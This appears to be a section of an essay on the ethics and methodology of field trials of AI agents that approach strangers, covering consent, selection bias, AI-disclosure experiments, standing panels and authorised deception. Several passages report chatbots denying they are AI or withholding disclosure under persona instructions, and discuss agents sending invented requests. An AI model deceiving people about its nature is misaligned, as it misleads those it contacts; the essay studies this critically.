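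The two errors cancel by luck, and the team can't tell that they have, because it observes p and the final 0.07 but can't see c, n or a separately. Better recruitment wouldn't help. If every manager agreed to take part and awareness had the same effect on all of them, the selection error would vanish and the team would find 0.034, about half the true effect. If only the original managers took part and knowing about the study strengthened the effect by 0.03 instead of weakening it, the team would find 0.13, twice the true effect.

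Errors that cancel for one agent may not cancel for another. Suppose a rival agent's reasons work equally well on everybody, with an effect of 0.08 among both the willing and the unwilling. With the same awareness error, the team would measure an effect of 0.05. It would then rank the rival below the first agent (0.05 against 0.07), although the rival's true effect is larger (0.08 against 0.064).

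### Who agrees to take part

The best-known measurement of selection error comes from the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network, which in the early 2000s asked stroke patients, or relatives on their behalf, for written consent to use their data. Even in the registry's second phase, only about half of eligible patients were enrolled. Of the enrolled patients, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of the rest. The death rate for both groups together was about 14 per cent, so data from the enrolled patients alone would have understated it by about half.

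Staff never approached some of the missing patients, so not all of them had refused. Hospitals also differed widely in how many patients they approached and how many agreed, which suggests that better recruitment could have reduced the gap. An agent trial would have similar gaps. The hall managers who never answer a request for consent may be the busiest ones, whose patience an agent is likely to test.

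People may also decline to join a study because they dislike one of the conditions they might be assigned. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Many of those who expected the most help from AI declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

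In the formula, c was smaller than n. In METR's raw figures, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among programmers from its earlier study and 4 per cent less among new recruits, but the margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

Asking an agent's users for consent can therefore remove the keenest people, who won't risk being assigned to work without the agent. For targets, the bias could well be in the opposite direction. A hall manager who detests automated email has good reason to refuse, and a trial without people like her will make the agent seem more welcome than it is.

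A large hiring experiment gives some idea of how large the selection effect can be when people choose whether to deal with an AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

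Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. They scored slightly lower on later tests than those who chose a human: 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skill. A firm that tried its AI interviewer only on willing applicants would therefore have had a somewhat weaker pool. These gaps are small compared with the one in the stroke registry. The interview itself may also have affected who went on to take the tests. Jabarian and Henkel compared choosers with applicants the firm had assigned to the same kind of interviewer, and most of the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustments.

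The 78 per cent is not a reliable measure of enthusiasm for AI, because applicants could have the AI interview at once, while a human interview usually meant waiting. The AI also phoned applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. An agent that asks for consent to its own trial may get more agreement than a neutral person would.

Of the applicants whom the firm assigned to an AI interviewer, 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel kept them in the comparison, so their main result, that 9.73 per cent of the AI group received job offers against 8.70 per cent of the human group, includes the effect of these refusals. They could do this because the firm assigned people before they could refuse. A team that drops refusers from the count leaves its results open to bias from who refused. Deferred consent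 can introduce the same bias, because people who dislike what happened may withdraw their data.

The effort required to take part in a study affects who ends up in it, as do people's principles. In *Better Together* (2025), another study of AI in recruitment, only about 25 per cent of invited applicants completed an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Those who finish may want the job more. Similarly, a long consent form could select for hall managers with spare time, whatever they think of AI.

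### Knowing that research is under way

A consent form for an agent trial would normally tell people that research is under way, that the other party is an AI, and what the team is testing. A team can disclose these facts separately. For example, an email can include an AI notice without mentioning research, and a volunteer can know that she is in a study without knowing its purpose. Awareness of each fact can introduce its own error into the results.

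The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are in a study. It is named after experiments at a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1933. Output rose among a group of closely supervised workers, though there are other explanations for the rise. Much later, Schwartz and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They sent a random sample of households five postcards telling them, then reminding them, that they were in a study of electricity use. Those households used 2.7 per cent less electricity, according to *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes*.

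Other estimates are far larger. *Effects of Study Design and Allocation on participant behaviour* describes a dental experiment in which people who knew they were in a trial differed from people who did not by about 1.5 standard deviations for six months. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average informed person would have done better than about 93 per cent of the uninformed. But the informed group also believed they had an experimental toothpaste, so the result can't isolate the effect of knowing about the research.

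*Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) found no change in how much healthcare the control group used. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies. Most show that taking part in research has some effect, but the studies vary too much to give a typical size or to explain when the effect occurs.

An influenza campaign in France shows why it matters whether a team reports the difference between two groups or only the level in one. Researchers put posters and pamphlets about vaccination in some doctors' waiting rooms and not in others. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* reports that vaccination rose by about 3 per cent in both groups, while it fell by 2.4 per cent across the district. If being in a study caused the rise, it affected both groups equally, and the comparison between them, which showed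 no effect from the posters, could still be sound. Anyone who had looked only at the surgeries with posters would have credited the posters with the rise.

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so a team that says a research notice would ruin its trial, or would do no harm, is guessing. If people must know about the research, the French case gives some reason to prefer trials that compare two agents over trials that report one agent's success rate.

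### Knowing that the other party is an AI

Researchers and companies that fear disclosure most often have in mind an experiment that is now old. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. These customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

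The drop was smaller when the company revealed the chatbot later in the call, and among customers with more experience of AI. Since people are more familiar with AI now, we might expect a weaker effect today. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much weaker effect among 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform, where revealing the chatbot at the start of a call reduced the probability of a response by about 11 per cent. Greater familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but so may the type of call, because a driver may want the load that a dispatcher is offering, whereas few people want a sales call.

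Labeling an argument as AI-written seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point more with the human label than with the AI label, which could easily be chance, and the AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label.

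Earlier work was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, since people can rate an AI poorly and still be influenced by what it tells them.

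In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat live with an AI that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label throughout. The chatbot's server received no information about who saw the label, so the AI could not adjust its behaviour. This precaution would be useful in agent trials, where a notice could otherwise affect the agent as well as the person.

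In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of participants realised they were talking to an AI, whether or not it was labelled. At most one or two people in a hundred could have learned anything from the label, so even a complete change in their reactions would hardly have moved the average. The experiment is good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot doesn't change how people react, but it is almost no evidence about how a label would affect a hall manager who would otherwise take an agent's email for a human's.

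At least for arguments, the author's identity seems to matter little, even when people are unsure of it. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39 per cent of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message and 31 per cent thought an AI had, while nearly everyone given a label believed it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, likewise found that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy beliefs whether they thought it was an AI or a human.

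These experiments do not test whether a label makes people ignore a message or leave a conversation. Their participants had signed up for a study and had a reason to read or chat to the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and concede that people facing a real campaign could ignore it, just as a hall manager can delete the email. According to Luo and colleagues, hang-ups do not fully explain the sales-call result, but their customers were free to hang up. An agent trial that depends on strangers answering is closer to the sales calls than to the persuasion experiments.

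Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent announced that it was an AI at the start of every interview, and its interviews still led to more job offers than those run by human recruiters. Applicants rated the AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural, and they accepted the resulting offers at similar rates. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive. The experiment had no group with an undisclosed AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. It shows that an agent that says it is an AI can do well with people who want something from the conversation.

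A drop in sales caused by an AI notice may not be a measurement error. Where the law requires the notice, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act does, customers would see it outside the trial too. If a company would lose four-fifths of its buyers by giving a notice it must give, it needs to know that. A trial that hid the AI would measure sales the company could not lawfully make.

### Whether people notice or ask

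Not telling participants about the AI does not ensure that they all think they are dealing with a human. *RealityTest* (2026), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, began with a survey of 503 British adults, 62.6 per cent of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of their examples came from customer service.

The researchers then showed 784 people in 49 countries a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 per cent of the responses asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life or set a task that would be difficult for a machine, and 37 per cent did not probe explicitly. Some of these respondents had misunderstood the instructions, but others looked for confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation. A hall manager in a real exchange would presumably ask less often,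 having not been told to find out.

People who ask whether they are talking to an AI may not get a straight answer. When researchers asked 17 text models directly, the share of answers disclosing that the model was an AI ranged from 8 to 92 per cent across models. A single instruction not to disclose this brought even the models with the highest rates below 30 per cent. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did.

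A team has limited control over whether its agent admits to being an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that longer descriptions of a role make models less likely to admit it, even if the description doesn't mention disclosure. Adding an instruction to always disclose helped some models more than others. A team that gives its agent a detailed persona as "Sam, events coordinator" may therefore unintentionally make it less likely to tell hall managers that it is an AI.

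An unlabelled trial mixes people who know they are dealing with an AI, people who suspect it and people who have no idea, in proportions the team did not choose. If two agents differ in how readily they admit to being an AI, a comparison of their success rates will partly measure that difference. A fixed notice at the top of every message at least gives everybody the same information. The team can send the notice from its own system, so that disclosure does not depend on the agent's honesty.

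### Knowing what the trial tests

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. This group argued back more and thought the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early and, if anything, wrote slightly more messages.

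The researchers revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which of them caused the effect. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would probably put most people on their guard. Saying only "we are studying how people respond to arguments" might do less. Still, unlike the AI label, this combined disclosure has a measured downside for a persuasion trial.

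*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and warnings about the agent's manipulative tactics reduced how far their beliefs shifted. The warnings lowered participants' ratings of the agent's intentions more than their stated willingness to rely on its advice. Trust in AI in general had also fallen in both groups by the end, after everyone had learned of the incentive. People who go through such a trial may bring that distrust to the next one, so a pool of regular volunteers could become less typical of the public over time.

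The table shows what these findings suggest for different kinds of agent trial. Several entries are inferences from the closest evidence, because none of the experiments above varied all three facts separately.

| Result the team wants | If people know research is under way | If people know it is an AI | If people know what the trial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent completes a task correctly | Probably survives, unless people help or trick the agent | Probably survives, with the same exception | Often survives |
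| Whether strangers answer, stay or buy | Unclear | Can change greatly, as Luo and colleagues found, but may be the right result where the law requires a notice | Probably changes |
| Whether an argument changes people's minds | Persuasion still occurs, but its size may differ | Largely survives | Does not survive intact; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found about half the effect |
| Whether people catch an agent's false statements | May change, if people read more carefully | May change for the same reason | Does not survive |
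| Whether people can tell that they face an AI | Probably survives if the notice does not mention AI | Does not survive | Does not survive |

Researchers can therefore use a research notice and an AI notice in more trials than the general complaint about spoiled results implies. The purpose of the study is harder to reveal, so researchers have long asked people to join a study without telling them its exact purpose until afterwards, as Gallegos and colleagues did when they described their study as a public opinion survey.

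### Estimating the errors

Researchers can sometimes measure how asking for consent changes their results. *Text messaging reminders for influenza vaccine in primary care* proposed using routine medical databases to compare the doctors' practices in a British trial with practices outside it. The comparison was meant to show whether the participating practices were typical and whether taking part had changed how they used text messages.

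A similar check would be possible on a booking website, which would already hold the reply times and discounts of managers who never joined a trial. Comparing willing and unwilling managers before the trial would show how their habits differed. A large difference would be a warning that the willing managers may not be representative, but the comparison would not measure n itself, since managers with the same habits might still react differently to an agent. Comparing the willing managers' records from before and after they agreed would give some idea of how knowing about the trial affected them, provided nothing else had changed.

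Awareness is easier to study by experiment. A team can randomly vary the notice among people who have agreed to take part, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with the AI label and the instructions. But everyone in such an experiment knows about the research, so the comparison can't show how that knowledge affects the results. Measuring that effect requires a group who don't know about the research, or who agreed earlier and don't know when the agent will contact them.

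## Broad consent given in advance

People can consent to a study in advance without knowing when they will take part. Broad consent became common with stored tissue and medical records. A hospital that freezes blood samples today can't know what researchers will want to measure in ten years, and by then many of the donors will have moved or died. So it asks donors once for consent to a range of research.

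### Stored tissue and data

In the United States, the Common Rule has allowed broad consent since its 2018 revision. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the request to describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. The request must also state which data or samples researchers might use, whether they might share them, what kinds of institution might do the research, and for how long (which can be indefinitely). Researchers who don't plan to tell donors about each study must warn them that they won't hear the details and might have refused some of the studies. An ethics committee cannot waive any of these requirements.

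When someone later wants to use the samples, nobody has to go back to the donors. Instead, under an exemption in the Department of Health and Human Services' *2018 Common Rule*, a committee checks the privacy safeguards and decides whether the new study falls within what the donors agreed to. The committee's chair or one experienced member can do this alone.

HHS's *Revised Common Rule Q&As* (2018) explains that if a person declines broad consent, a committee cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable material, although researchers may still use it in a form that identifies nobody. A committee can still grant a waiver for people who were never asked, which gives researchers a reason not to ask. The same guidance acknowledges that many researchers may prefer the options that existed before broad consent.

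The form must also tell donors that they can stop at any time without penalty, but stopping can mean several things. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, lets them choose between no further contact, no further access to their health records, and no further use of their samples and data. Even the last option cannot remove a volunteer's data from finished analyses.

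In the European Union, Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, accepts broad consent because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. People may consent to certain areas of scientific research if the researchers keep to recognised ethical standards, and should be able to choose some areas and not others. Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the board of European data-protection authorities, accept both broad consent and "dynamic" consent, in which researchers return to people as new projects take shape. Broad consent still requires a meaningful description of the research area, and Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* notes that the draft does not let anyone store data for unspecified "scientific research purposes".

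None of these provisions is enough to let an agent write to anybody. The American provision covers only storing existing material and using it later, and HHS's guidance excludes research that collects information through direct interaction. The European provisions concern what researchers do with data. The closest model for advance consent to something researchers do to people comes from medical trials.

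### Randomising first, asking later

In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed that researchers randomly assign patients to treatments before asking for consent. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) describes two versions. With single consent, researchers ask only the patients assigned to the new treatment, while the others receive their usual care and generally never learn of the trial. With double consent, researchers ask both groups but tell each patient only about their own assigned treatment. Patients who refuse still count as members of their assigned group.

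Zelen wanted to make trials easier for doctors and patients to join. He also wanted to avoid disappointing patients who hear about a new treatment and then don't get it, since they may drop out or report worse results. Sometimes few people refuse after randomisation. *A 12-month structured exercise reduces epicardial adipose volume in a frequency-dependent manner* reports that 13 of 156 people (8.3 per cent) declined in an exercise trial at Fujian Provincial Hospital in China. But researchers need a committee's waiver to randomise first, and under single consent half the participants may never be asked for their consent.

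In trials within cohorts, researchers ask everyone for consent early and in general terms. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* (Kessels, May and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. When patients join a long-term study that follows their health, researchers also ask whether they may randomise them in future trials. When a new treatment becomes available, researchers select some of the eligible members at random and offer it to them, with full information and a second consent form. The remaining eligible members serve as the comparison group without being told about that trial. Everyone in the cohort receives the results afterwards.

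*The DiReCT study* tried out the procedure with people seeking help for common mental health problems. Researchers stressed to them that their early agreement was only to receive offers of treatment, not to accept them.

### One trial, from invitation to refusal

UMBRELLA is a cohort of breast cancer patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. *The Utrecht cohort for Multiple BREast cancer intervention studies and Long-term evaLuAtion* (Young-Afat, van Gils and colleagues, 2017) reports that 1,308 of 1,486 invited patients (88 per cent) joined. Of those, 1,138 agreed to randomisation in future trials, or 77 per cent of everyone invited.

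One of those trials, HONEY, tested hyperbaric oxygen therapy, in which patients breathe pure oxygen in a pressurised chamber, as a treatment for pain and other late effects of radiotherapy. When planning the trial, Batenburg, van den Bongard and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the effect of hyperbaric oxygen therapy in breast cancer patients*, expected half the women offered the therapy to accept. *Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy and Late Local Toxic Effects* (Mink van der Molen, Batenburg and colleagues) reports that 31 of 125 (25 per cent) accepted and completed it. Some of the other 94 may have started and stopped. The most common reason for declining was the effort of the treatment, which took 30 to 40 two-hour sessions, five days a week.

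Because so few women accepted the therapy, the result was hard to interpret. At follow-up, 58 of 115 women in the group offered the therapy had moderate or severe pain (50 per cent), compared with 32 of 52 in the comparison group (62 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. It also measures the effect of offering the therapy, whereas a patient deciding whether to have eight weeks of pressure-chamber treatment wants to know the effect of receiving it.

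The second effect requires a comparison with women in the other group who would have completed the therapy if they had received the offer. Nobody can pick those women out, but simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how they fared:

- Of the women offered the therapy, 84 with follow-up data did not complete it, and 48 of those (57 per cent) had pain.
- If the comparison group was similar, about 25 per cent of its 52 women, or 12.9, would have completed the therapy and 39.1 would not.
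- If 57 per cent of those 39.1 had pain, they account for 22.3 of the 32 women with pain.
- That leaves 9.7 of the 12.9 would-be completers with pain, or 75 per cent.

Of the 31 women who completed the therapy, 10 (32 per cent) had pain. These figures match those that Mink van der Molen and colleagues report, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on the women who turned it down.

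An agent trial would need both figures too. If most hall managers ignore an agent's email, the average over everyone who received it measures the effect of sending it, and the team needs a calculation like this one to estimate the effect on managers who reply. The assumption is less likely to hold here, because an irritating email can affect someone who never answers it. A team should also plan for more refusals than it expects. Kessels and colleagues list three other cancer trials with refusal rates of 45, 27 and 27 per cent, against forecasts of 30, 20 and 10 per cent respectively.

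A more basic difference between the cancer trials and agent trials is what early consent has to cover. In HONEY, it covered random selection and the use of data, and women selected for the treatment were then asked for specific consent to it. In an agent trial, the agent's approach is usually what is being tested, so a second request would reveal it. Early consent then has to cover the treatment too, which none of these medical designs require.

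### A standing panel

A standing panel is a group of people who agree that a person or an AI agent may approach them for research at unannounced times, within listed limits. For example, a team recruiting hall managers might use a consent form that limits the topics to bookings, prices and facilities, and promises at most one approach every few months and 20 minutes' work each time. The agent would never ask for passwords or payment or mention legal action, and the team would release any date it had reserved before the hall lost a real booking.

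Having people make some of the approaches gives the team a human comparison group. It also means a member who suspects a test can't conclude that she is dealing with a machine. In the European Union, a company's agent would still have to identify itself as an AI at first contact, because a consent form signed months earlier hardly counts as notice that a particular email comes from one.

Most of the other safeguards can come from the procedures for stored tissue. An independent committee would check each trial against the consent form before the agent contacts anyone. Members could call or write to a person, not the agent, to leave the panel entirely or to stop new approaches while letting the team keep earlier data. The team should also adopt the American rule on refusals, so that if a manager declines to join, it does not later seek a waiver to test its agent on her anyway. The agent's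 email software should block messages to any address outside the panel, since the model may not follow its instructions.

A federally funded American team could not use the Common Rule's broad consent for this panel, because it involves direct interaction with members. The team could instead ask members for ordinary consent to one long study in which it approaches them repeatedly, or use the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". That exemption covers adults who agree beforehand to something brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass them. A short exchange about the price of a hall might qualify, but a week of hard bargaining probably would not. If the team misleads members about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only when they have agreed beforehand to be misled.

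The form will be harder to write than it sounds. *eConsent administered by Community Health Workers*, on a cohort in Lesotho, notes that people joining such a cohort must understand the data collection and the future randomisation at the same time, so the information is usually more complex than for an ordinary trial. A hall manager would also be giving away her employer's time, so the employer may need to agree too.

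### How large the panel has to be

With a larger panel, a team can wait longer before testing the same member again, which gives that member time to stop watching for tests. The rates in this example are assumptions chosen to show how panel size is related to members' suspicion.

A team wants to make 200 approaches a month and spreads them evenly over N members, so each member hears from it every N/200 months. After each approach, the team tells her that it was a test. For a while she is alert, with a 30 per cent chance of suspecting any given enquiry, and that chance falls by a quarter with each month that passes. When the next test arrives, the chance that she suspects it is:

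s = 0.30 × 0.75^(N/200)

Suppose unsuspecting managers grant a discount 8 percentage points more often when the agent gives a reason for wanting it, while suspicious managers respond the same way with or without a reason. If a share s of the managers are suspicious, the team will measure an effect of 8 × (1 − s) percentage points.

| Members | Months between approaches | Chance that a member suspects the test | Measured effect (true effect: 8 points) |
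|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 22.5% | 6.2 points |
| 600 | 3 | 12.7% | 7.0 points |
| 1,200 | 6 | 5.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2,400 | 12 | 1.0% | 7.9 points |

Expanding the panel from 200 members to 1,200 removes most of the error, and doubling it again gains little. New members are presumably also alert, so the team should not test them for the first few months. It could also tell members about all their tests at once at the end of the year. That would give suspicion longer to fade, but people would spend months not knowing what had happened to them.

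Panels lose active members over time. In UMBRELLA, the share of patients who returned their questionnaires fell from 80 per cent at the start to 67 per cent after two years. If a panel of 1,200 shrank at that rate, about 1,000 active members would remain, each would hear from the team every five months, and the chance of suspicion would rise to about 7 per cent. The team would have to recruit continually or make fewer approaches.

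Suspicion also affects people outside the study. If a manager gets 40 genuine enquiries a month, she will suspect about 12 of those customers of being researchers in her first month on the panel, and she may answer them late or not at all. With 1,200 members, only about one enquiry in 241 is a test. Telling members this at the start might make them less suspicious sooner.

A team can replace the assumed 30 per cent with a measurement by asking a random sample of members each month whether they think they have been tested. The sample should include members who have not been tested, since their answers show how often people mistake ordinary messages for tests.

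### Agreeing to what nobody has described

The main objection to broad consent is that people can't agree to something nobody has described to them. Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017) apply this objection to trials within cohorts in *TwiC or treat?*. Research exposes people to risk for the benefit of others. Following Kant, they argue that this treats a participant merely as a means unless she adopts the study's aims as her own, which she can't do without knowing them. On this view, it isn't enough for her to agree to everything that will happen to her, or for researchers to state an aim so vague that it would fit any study of her disease.

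Weijer and colleagues are most critical of the earliest trials within cohorts, in which researchers told people joining the cohort nothing about future trials. They call that approach unethical. They prefer the later version, in which members agree to randomisation in advance, but still think researchers need a committee's permission to modify the usual consent.

Weijer and colleagues were answering two defences of the design. Kim and colleagues argue that members of the comparison group have consented to the draw and to the use of their data, and that nothing else happens to them. Vickers and colleagues argue that patients do better with information when they need it than with a long account of treatments they may never get. Weijer and colleagues reply that there was not yet any evidence of that benefit, and that less distress is not the same as more autonomy. Kessels and colleagues report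 that patients in such cancer trials had no ethical objection to serving as a comparison group without further notice. That is reassuring, but someone who holds Weijer's view could say that people often don't mind things they should have had the chance to refuse.

The disagreement is about whether a person consents only to what will happen to her or also to its purpose. I suspect most hall managers would care about both.

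A manager might give 20 minutes to a public body checking whether agents lie, but refuse it to a company training its agent to negotiate lower prices from her, even if both sent her the same email. Limits on topic, frequency and risk don't account for this difference, so the form also has to list the purposes and the kinds of sponsor, and let members cross some out, much as Recital 33 lets people choose among areas of research.

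Independent approval helps because a company running a trial has an interest in interpreting the limits loosely. But a committee can only apply the description in the consent form, and if that description is "research on AI", almost any trial will pass.

Renewal gives members a chance to correct a bad description. Once a year, the team could send each member a list of the trials she was in, with their purposes, and ask whether she wants to stay and which trials she would have refused. If 2 members in 100 object to a trial, the description was probably fair, but if 30 do, the team should rewrite the form and ask everyone again. The correction comes too late for trials already run, so a panel suits approaches that would do little harm even to someone who would have said no.

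### Whether terms of service can count

Users give companies a kind of advance agreement when they accept the terms of service to open an account. Facebook's experiment on its users' moods is the best-known attempt to treat such terms as consent to research. It covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook left some positive posts out of some users' feeds and some negative posts out of others', and compared both groups with users whose feeds lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

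Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in June 2014. They wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts, and that this acceptance constituted informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Forbes reported that the policy had not mentioned research at the time of the experiment, and that Facebook added the word four months later.

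Adding the word "research" to Facebook's data policy earlier would not have turned the policy into broad consent. A reasonable person who saw "research" in a list of data uses would not expect the company to adjust the mood of their feed. Users could refuse only by giving up Facebook, and no independent committee checked beforehand whether the experiment fell within what they had accepted. Nobody told them that they might be in studies they would have declined.

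Bit by Bit mentions the scientific defence for not asking users' consent, which is that they might have behaved differently if they had known about an experiment on emotions. A standing panel would have largely met that concern. Facebook could have asked users for permission to test changes to their feeds at unannounced times over the next year. It had more than 800 million users, so if one in a hundred had agreed, it would have had over ten times as many volunteers as it needed. The volunteers might have differed from other users, but Facebook could have studied those differences too.

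Terms of service are also a weak basis for consent in agent trials because they bind only the people who accept them. A person who uses a booking agent has accepted its developer's terms, but the hall manager who receives its email has not. A booking website could reach hall managers by putting a clause about AI testing into its terms for venues. For acceptance to count as broad consent, the clause would need a separate tick box, a description of the tests, and a way to refuse without losing the listing. With those additions, the website would be recruiting a panel.

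### People a panel does not reach

In UMBRELLA, the patients who agreed to future randomisation were much like those who did not. Their average age was 57, compared with 60 for the others, and the remaining differences were marginal. Researchers can't assume the same of a panel of hall managers, because UMBRELLA recruited in person. A researcher in Utrecht explained the cohort to each patient half an hour before a hospital appointment. A team that recruits by email will get far fewer acceptances, which leaves more room for selection bias.

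Members also learn from repeated tests. A manager may get better at spotting agents or bargaining with them, even if she no longer suspects each message. Comparing new members with long-standing ones in the same trial would show how much this matters, and a fixed term of, say, two years would limit the effect.

A panel's consent covers targets but not bystanders such as the manager's assistant. The team could invite the whole office to join the panel, or give the agent only tasks that a member can finish alone, though limiting the tasks makes the test less like ordinary work.

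A panel also cannot show whom an agent would contact if it were free to choose, because the software blocks every address outside the panel. That restriction would have prevented the AI Village's agents from sending Rob Pike a thank-you letter, but the operators would then not have learned from the letter that their agents would write to strangers like him.

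## Agreed deception and explanation afterwards

Members of a standing panel know that a test will take place at some point, but knowing this is not the same as agreeing to be deceived. Many agent trials involve telling participants something untrue. For example, an agent might ask for a hall on behalf of someone organising a retirement party when no party is planned.

### Withholding, lying and impersonating

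Researchers can withhold a fact, such as a study's purpose. They can state a falsehood, for instance that a party is taking place. They can also impersonate someone by sending a message that seems to come from that person. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, a guide for the university's researchers, defines deception as purposefully leading participants to believe something untrue about the research.

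Research on placebos, treatments with no active ingredient, uses both withholding and lying. In an ordinary blinded drug trial, patients know they will get either the drug or a placebo, but not which. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, discuss a more deceptive method, the balanced placebo design. Researchers tell half the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting the placebo, then give the drug to only some people in each half, so they lie to two of the four resulting groups. This lets them separate the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it. An agent trial could copy the design by telling people, truthfully or not, that they are writing to a human or to an AI.

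A booking agent that doesn't mention the research is withholding a fact. If the party it is booking a hall for is invented, the agent is also stating a falsehood, and the hall manager may lose money by turning away a real customer to keep the date free. The team can avoid this by giving the agent a real user's booking. An agent that signs its emails "Sam, events coordinator" is posing as an invented person, as the AI accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit did. Using a real colleague's name is worse, because the colleague hasn't agreed to it either.

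A short instruction to an agent can lead to lies that nobody on the team wrote. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) instructed a chatbot called Day to present itself as human. It told one participant that it had eaten leftover pizza, and when she asked how an AI could do that, it said it wasn't an AI. The participants had signed a form consenting to chat with an AI that mimics people, so the denial probably misled few of them. A hall manager who asked the same question would have only the agent's answer to go on.

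### When psychologists may deceive people

The American Psychological Association's guidelines, as Miller and colleagues reproduce them, allow psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists must not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

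A persuasion trial that hides the AI may fail the first condition, because the label made little difference in Gallegos and colleagues' study. The distress condition is hard to check before the agent has written anything.

Miller and colleagues think the three conditions are too weak, because some people would refuse to join any study that deceived them and the conditions give them no chance to refuse. An explanation afterwards can limit the harm, but Miller and colleagues compare it to compensation for negligence, which does not cancel the infringement of a person's rights.

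### Asking people to accept deception

In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) proposed "second order consent", in which researchers tell people before they enrol that the study uses deception. Participants then agree to the deception without knowing what it is. Miller and colleagues later called this authorised deception and drafted a paragraph for the consent form. In it, researchers tell participants that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that valid results depend on the deception, that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that the investigator will explain everything at the end.

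The assurance about risks is essential because people who know that part of a form is false have no other reason to believe what it says about possible harm.

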